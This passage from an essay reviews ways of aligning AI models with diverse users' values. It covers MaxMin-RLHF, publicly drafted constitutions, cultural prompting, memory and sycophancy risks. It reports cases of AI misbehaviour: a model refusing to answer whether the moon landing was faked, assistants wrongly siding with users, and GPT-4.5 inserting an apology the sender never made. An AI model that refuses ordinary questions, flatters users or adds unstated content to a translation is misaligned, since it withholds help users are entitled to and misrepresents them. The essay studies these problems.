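Better data still leaves a developer to decide what to do when groups disagree. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replace the usual average with a rule that favours whichever group is doing worst:

1. Start with a separate reward model for each suspected group of raters.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
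3. Retrain each reward model on its own raters, and repeat until the assignments settle.
4. While training the assistant, keep checking which group's reward is lowest and adjust the assistant in that group's favour.

This doesn't require anyone to say which group they belong to. In the two-group model, the rule would give the halfway policy of 0.5, which helps the minority but multiplies the majority's loss by about six.

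The majority did better than that in the tests. With ten majority users for every minority user, an ordinary reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, worse than tossing a coin. Averaged over three pairs of groups, assistants trained in the ordinary way beat the starting model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. Assistants trained with the new rule beat it about 57% of the time by either group's standards.

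The majority probably lost nothing because the groups' wishes were compatible. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, for example, the majority wanted positive text and the minority wanted short text, and a review can be both. A single answer is less likely to satisfy both people who think a couple should decide on their marriage and people who think the families should. In the larger tests, GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the results, on only 50 prompts.

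According to *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), training that tries to protect the worst-served group produces worse results for a minority as its share of the population falls, presumably because there are too few comparisons to learn from. This training also gives the most influence to the group that is hardest to please, even if what it wants is unreasonable.

### Rules that the public drafts

Developers can also ask the public to write the rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 American adults proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. A program sorted the voters into two opinion groups and scored each proposal by

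group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A proposal needed a score of about 0.72 to pass. If 95% of one group and 70% of the other agreed with it, it would score 0.67 and fail. This protects small groups from rules they dislike, but it also means the final rules mostly cover what nearly everyone agrees on, so they may offer little guidance where users' values clash.

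Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's own, keeping the rest of the training identical. This is very close to the ideal way to isolate the effect of developer norms:

| | Public's rules | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge exam | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6 | 8 |

An Elo gap of 2 points means human raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's rules about 50.3% of the time, so they found the two equally helpful. The model with the public's rules also showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test.

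The public's rules had a mixed effect on refusals. The model with these rules explained why the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while the other model refused to answer. But the first model seems to have declined more often to give opinions on political survey questions. The researchers picked some of their prompts to bring out differences, so the examples can't show how often ordinary users would notice a difference.

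These results suggest that a developer can change a model's norms without making it less capable, which would make it practical to offer several versions. They don't show that people benefit from norms closer to their own, because nobody compared raters who agreed with the public's rules with raters who didn't. A single public constitution also has the same weakness as a company's, because it governs the model even for users who disagree with it, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out.

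### Locally built models

A country could instead train a model at home, but the case of Sarvam-M shows that this doesn't guarantee local values. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, found the same with two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1. They gave the models a values survey by the psychologist Geert Hofstede in English and in Chinese, with prompts that named the United States, China or no country. In all six combinations, both models' answers were closer to American values than to Chinese ones. The closest match with China came from an American model, GPT-4.1, when it answered in Chinese.

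These distances, however, depend on constants that each researcher chooses for the survey's scoring formulas, and the constants behind the published country scores aren't public (Asseri and Asseri, 2026, *Calibrated to Whom?*). Different constants could change how far DeepSeek appears to be from each country, and possibly which country it appears closer to.

Baidu's ErnieBot largely reflected Chinese norms in Tan and colleagues' tests, so local training sometimes produces local values. A local developer may also have more to offer in language, local facts and price, which could raise task success and adoption regardless of the model's values. But small local models can also perform much worse, like the ones that answered attacks with nonsense.

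### Naming the user's country

The easiest method is *cultural prompting*, telling an existing model which country's perspective to take. In Tao and colleagues' study, it moved models' survey answers closer to local values for 71–81% of countries and territories. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), it reduced the total distance from local values across six countries for seven of eight models, though results for France were much worse than expected.

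A model can change its answers a lot without getting any closer to the people it is supposed to represent. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend measuring

improvement = distance from the group by default − distance from the group when steered

By this measure, naming the country improved GPT-4o's answers for Jordan in Tao and colleagues' study but made them worse for Finland.

Newer models are still surprisingly poor at estimating how everyday manners differ between countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Each scenario placed one of 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in one of ten situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average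 ratings.

The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at predicting which societies were more accepting of a behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.33 between estimated and real ratings. The predictions were better for kissing and flirting than for ordinary behaviour such as talking.

A rough calculation shows how little the society's name helped. If the estimates vary *k* times as much as the real ratings and correlate with them at *r*, their squared error, relative to treating every society as average, is

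1 + k² − 2kr

For Gemini (k = 0.47, r = 0.33), this is 0.91, so its knowledge of each society removed about 9% of the error. For Claude (k = 0.47, r = 0.23), it is 1.00, so there was no improvement. This calculation applies averages to a typical scenario and ignores noise in the survey, which makes the models look slightly worse than they are. The error is smallest when k equals r, so models with this little knowledge should predict smaller cultural differences.

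On the World Values Survey, by contrast, naming the country reduced recent models' errors by more than half. Models may have learned a lot about that survey because people have written so much about it.

Changing the language as well has inconsistent effects. Eriksson and colleagues found that asking in the local language raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. But none of the models could reproduce the differences between Algerians and Saudis, who had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

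Asseri and Asseri found that Arabic made national differences smaller. In September 2026, they tested JEV, a model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. They described matching Saudi and American respondents and compared the difference in JEV's answers, *d*, with the difference in Hofstede's published scores, *h*:

share covered = (d · h) / |h|²

discrepancy = |d − h| / |h|

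The share covered measures how far the answers moved in the right direction, while the discrepancy measures how far they ended up from the target, including any movement in other directions. JEV covered 87% of the difference in English and 62% in Arabic, but the discrepancy was about 60% in both languages. In English, nearly all of the discrepancy came from movement in other directions. For example, JEV made Saudis less oriented toward the long term than Americans, while Hofstede's scores show the opposite. The share covered alone would make the English answers seem much better than they were.

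Luther and Brown also found that cultural prompting worked better in English. Across their six models, naming China in the prompt reduced the distance from Chinese values by 29.8% in English but only 7.5% in Chinese, and the final distance was smaller in English. People who write in their own language may therefore get less from cultural prompting than people who can switch to English.

### From survey answers to useful work

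A model with accurate knowledge of a culture may still not use it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested whether models choose measurement units that suit the user. The models could work out a user's background and recall the local units, but they often didn't use those units unless the prompt led them through the steps in order. Following an organisation's values more closely may also not make a model's decisions more accurate. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how closely models followed the values behind organisations' decisions, and in one area, models with very different scores made similarly accurate decisions.

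An experiment on translation comes closer to measuring usefulness. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five emails from American employees to a supervisor into Japanese. One prompt just asked for a translation, another said that the reader was a Japanese supervisor and asked for a suitable tone, and the most detailed one explained Japanese business etiquette. Fifty native speakers read all the versions and rated them from 1 to 7:

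| Prompt | Appropriateness | Intention to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Just translate | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Names the reader's culture | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Explains Japanese etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

The detailed prompt did significantly better than the plain one on both measures. The improvements were small, partly because the plain translations already scored well. Still, readers judged the translations in this experiment, which they didn't do in Sakai and colleagues' study of email drafts. The readers only imagined being the supervisor, so their ratings don't show whether a real supervisor would extend a deadline. The improvement also came from telling the model who the reader was and how Japanese emails work, so it reflects local knowledge at least as much as shared values.

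One of the translations shows how cultural fit can go too far. An employee had asked for more time because a colleague's data wasn't up to date. With the detailed prompt, GPT-4.5 added an apology for "my failure to check properly." This may sound suitably humble in Japanese, but the employee hadn't admitted to this, and a sender who can't read Japanese wouldn't know it had been added.

### Memory and settings

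Steering can also use the information an assistant has about one person. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish the two, because a system can predict one user's wishes without representing anybody else's. The distinction hardly matters to someone who wants help with a letter.

Memory requires no effort from the user, but it may lack the most relevant facts. If it leaves out religion to protect privacy, as ChatGPT's does by default, the assistant has to guess the user's values from other details.

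Such guesses are wrong most often when they place someone in a small group. Suppose that 5% of users hold some set of beliefs, and that an assistant classifies 90% of people correctly, whether or not they hold those beliefs. Of every 1,000 users, it will correctly place 45 in the group and wrongly add 95 others. About two-thirds of the people who get advice meant for the group won't belong to it.

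Personal details can also hurt performance on tasks where they are irrelevant. For example, user profiles lowered most models' scores on a test of emotional understanding.

A setting lets users say what they want. Tenzer and colleagues suggest a menu where someone could pick a "Japanese workplace" profile. In the two-group model, if a quarter of minority users choose the right setting and everyone else keeps the policy of 0.2, the average loss falls from 0.16 to about 0.13 and nobody is worse off. But most people may never open the menu, and those who do are likely to be the more skilled users. When a question depends on values, an assistant could reach more people by asking what they want, such as whether to include religious considerations.

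### Which outcomes the methods should change

The tests can be compared with what each method ought to achieve if value mismatches really do make models less useful:

| Method | Expected effect | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting several views | Better advice, fewer refusals on contested topics | How many real views the answers cover |
| Feedback from more people | Better advice, higher adoption | People's ratings and a model's judgements |
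| Protecting the worst-served group | Better advice for minorities, perhaps worse for the majority | A model's judgements on behalf of simulated users |
| Public rules | More or fewer refusals, depending on the rules | Exam scores, helpfulness ratings and examples of refusals |
| Locally built models | Higher adoption, and more or less task success depending on the model's ability | Survey fit, writing style and the usefulness of ideas |
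| Cultural prompting | Better advice, more task success with local audiences | Survey fit, readers' ratings and stated intentions |
| Memory | Better advice when the guess is right, worse when it is wrong | Changes in answers and accuracy |
| User settings | Better advice, fewer refusals, higher adoption | Changes in survey answers after users state their politics |

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views, which shows that doing so doesn't require an elaborate system. But a list of views may annoy someone who wanted a recommendation, and coverage scores don't measure that.

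There is least reason to expect any of these methods to improve task success, because so many tasks don't involve values. The public's rules left exam scores unchanged, as they should have. The evidence on adoption is the thinnest, because none of the tests here followed people long enough to see whether they kept using a better-matched assistant.

### Stereotypes and differences within countries

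In each of the five countries that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, a substantial share of people preferred each of the four combinations of traditional or secular values with survival or self-expression values. Steering a model by its users' nationality misses this variation because it treats people from one country as wanting similar things.

A model can even predict national opinion correctly while being wrong about every group. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a country with two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other favour some option. A model that swaps the two groups' views will still predict correctly that 50% of the country favours the option, but will be off by 60 percentage points for each group.

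Asseri and Asseri found signs of stereotyping within countries too. Changing a respondent's age moved JEV's answers about as much as changing their nationality. Changing the respondent's gender moved the answers more for Saudis than for Americans.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that broad categories can hide differences among the people in them, and suggest considering several characteristics together. But the resulting groups soon become too small for precise estimates. A survey of 1,000 people split by two genders, three age groups and four religions has an average of about 42 people per combination, and a result of 50% among 42 people has a margin of error of 15 percentage points.

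Wu and Bodhwani prefer people's actual choices over labels. They also recommend including questions on which the groups agree, since any difference a model finds there must be false. A user's own statement of values is better still, because it works for the secular engineer in Amman as well as the neighbours.

### Agreement and safety limits

An assistant that adapts to its users' values could easily start telling them what they want to hear. Kirk and colleagues warn that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests, and in the sycophancy experiments, people liked assistants that wrongly took their side. Training on more people's preferences, or remembering one person's more accurately, could make this worse.

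Supporters of pluralistic alignment can reply that an assistant can follow a user's values without agreeing with the user's judgments. If a user puts family first, the assistant can give advice that does too and still say that a plan to lend a brother money will fail. Sorensen and colleagues also recommend presenting several views when people ask for advice, because this encourages them to think instead of accepting the first answer. That would counter sycophancy, but only if the assistant keeps presenting several views after learning which one the user prefers.

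Pluralism also needs limits. A model that matched a population's distribution of views would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest restricting such a model to reasonable answers and allowing steering only within an acceptable range, which could exclude hate speech, for instance. Somebody has to set that range, so developers' norms would still limit which values users can choose, even though developers would no longer choose one set of values for everyone.

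The case for a limit, like the case for any developer norm, is strongest when it protects people other than the user, such as a landlord's tenants. A developer has much less reason to decide whether a model should mention God to a grieving user, or how bluntly it should criticise a business plan, because those choices mainly affect the user.
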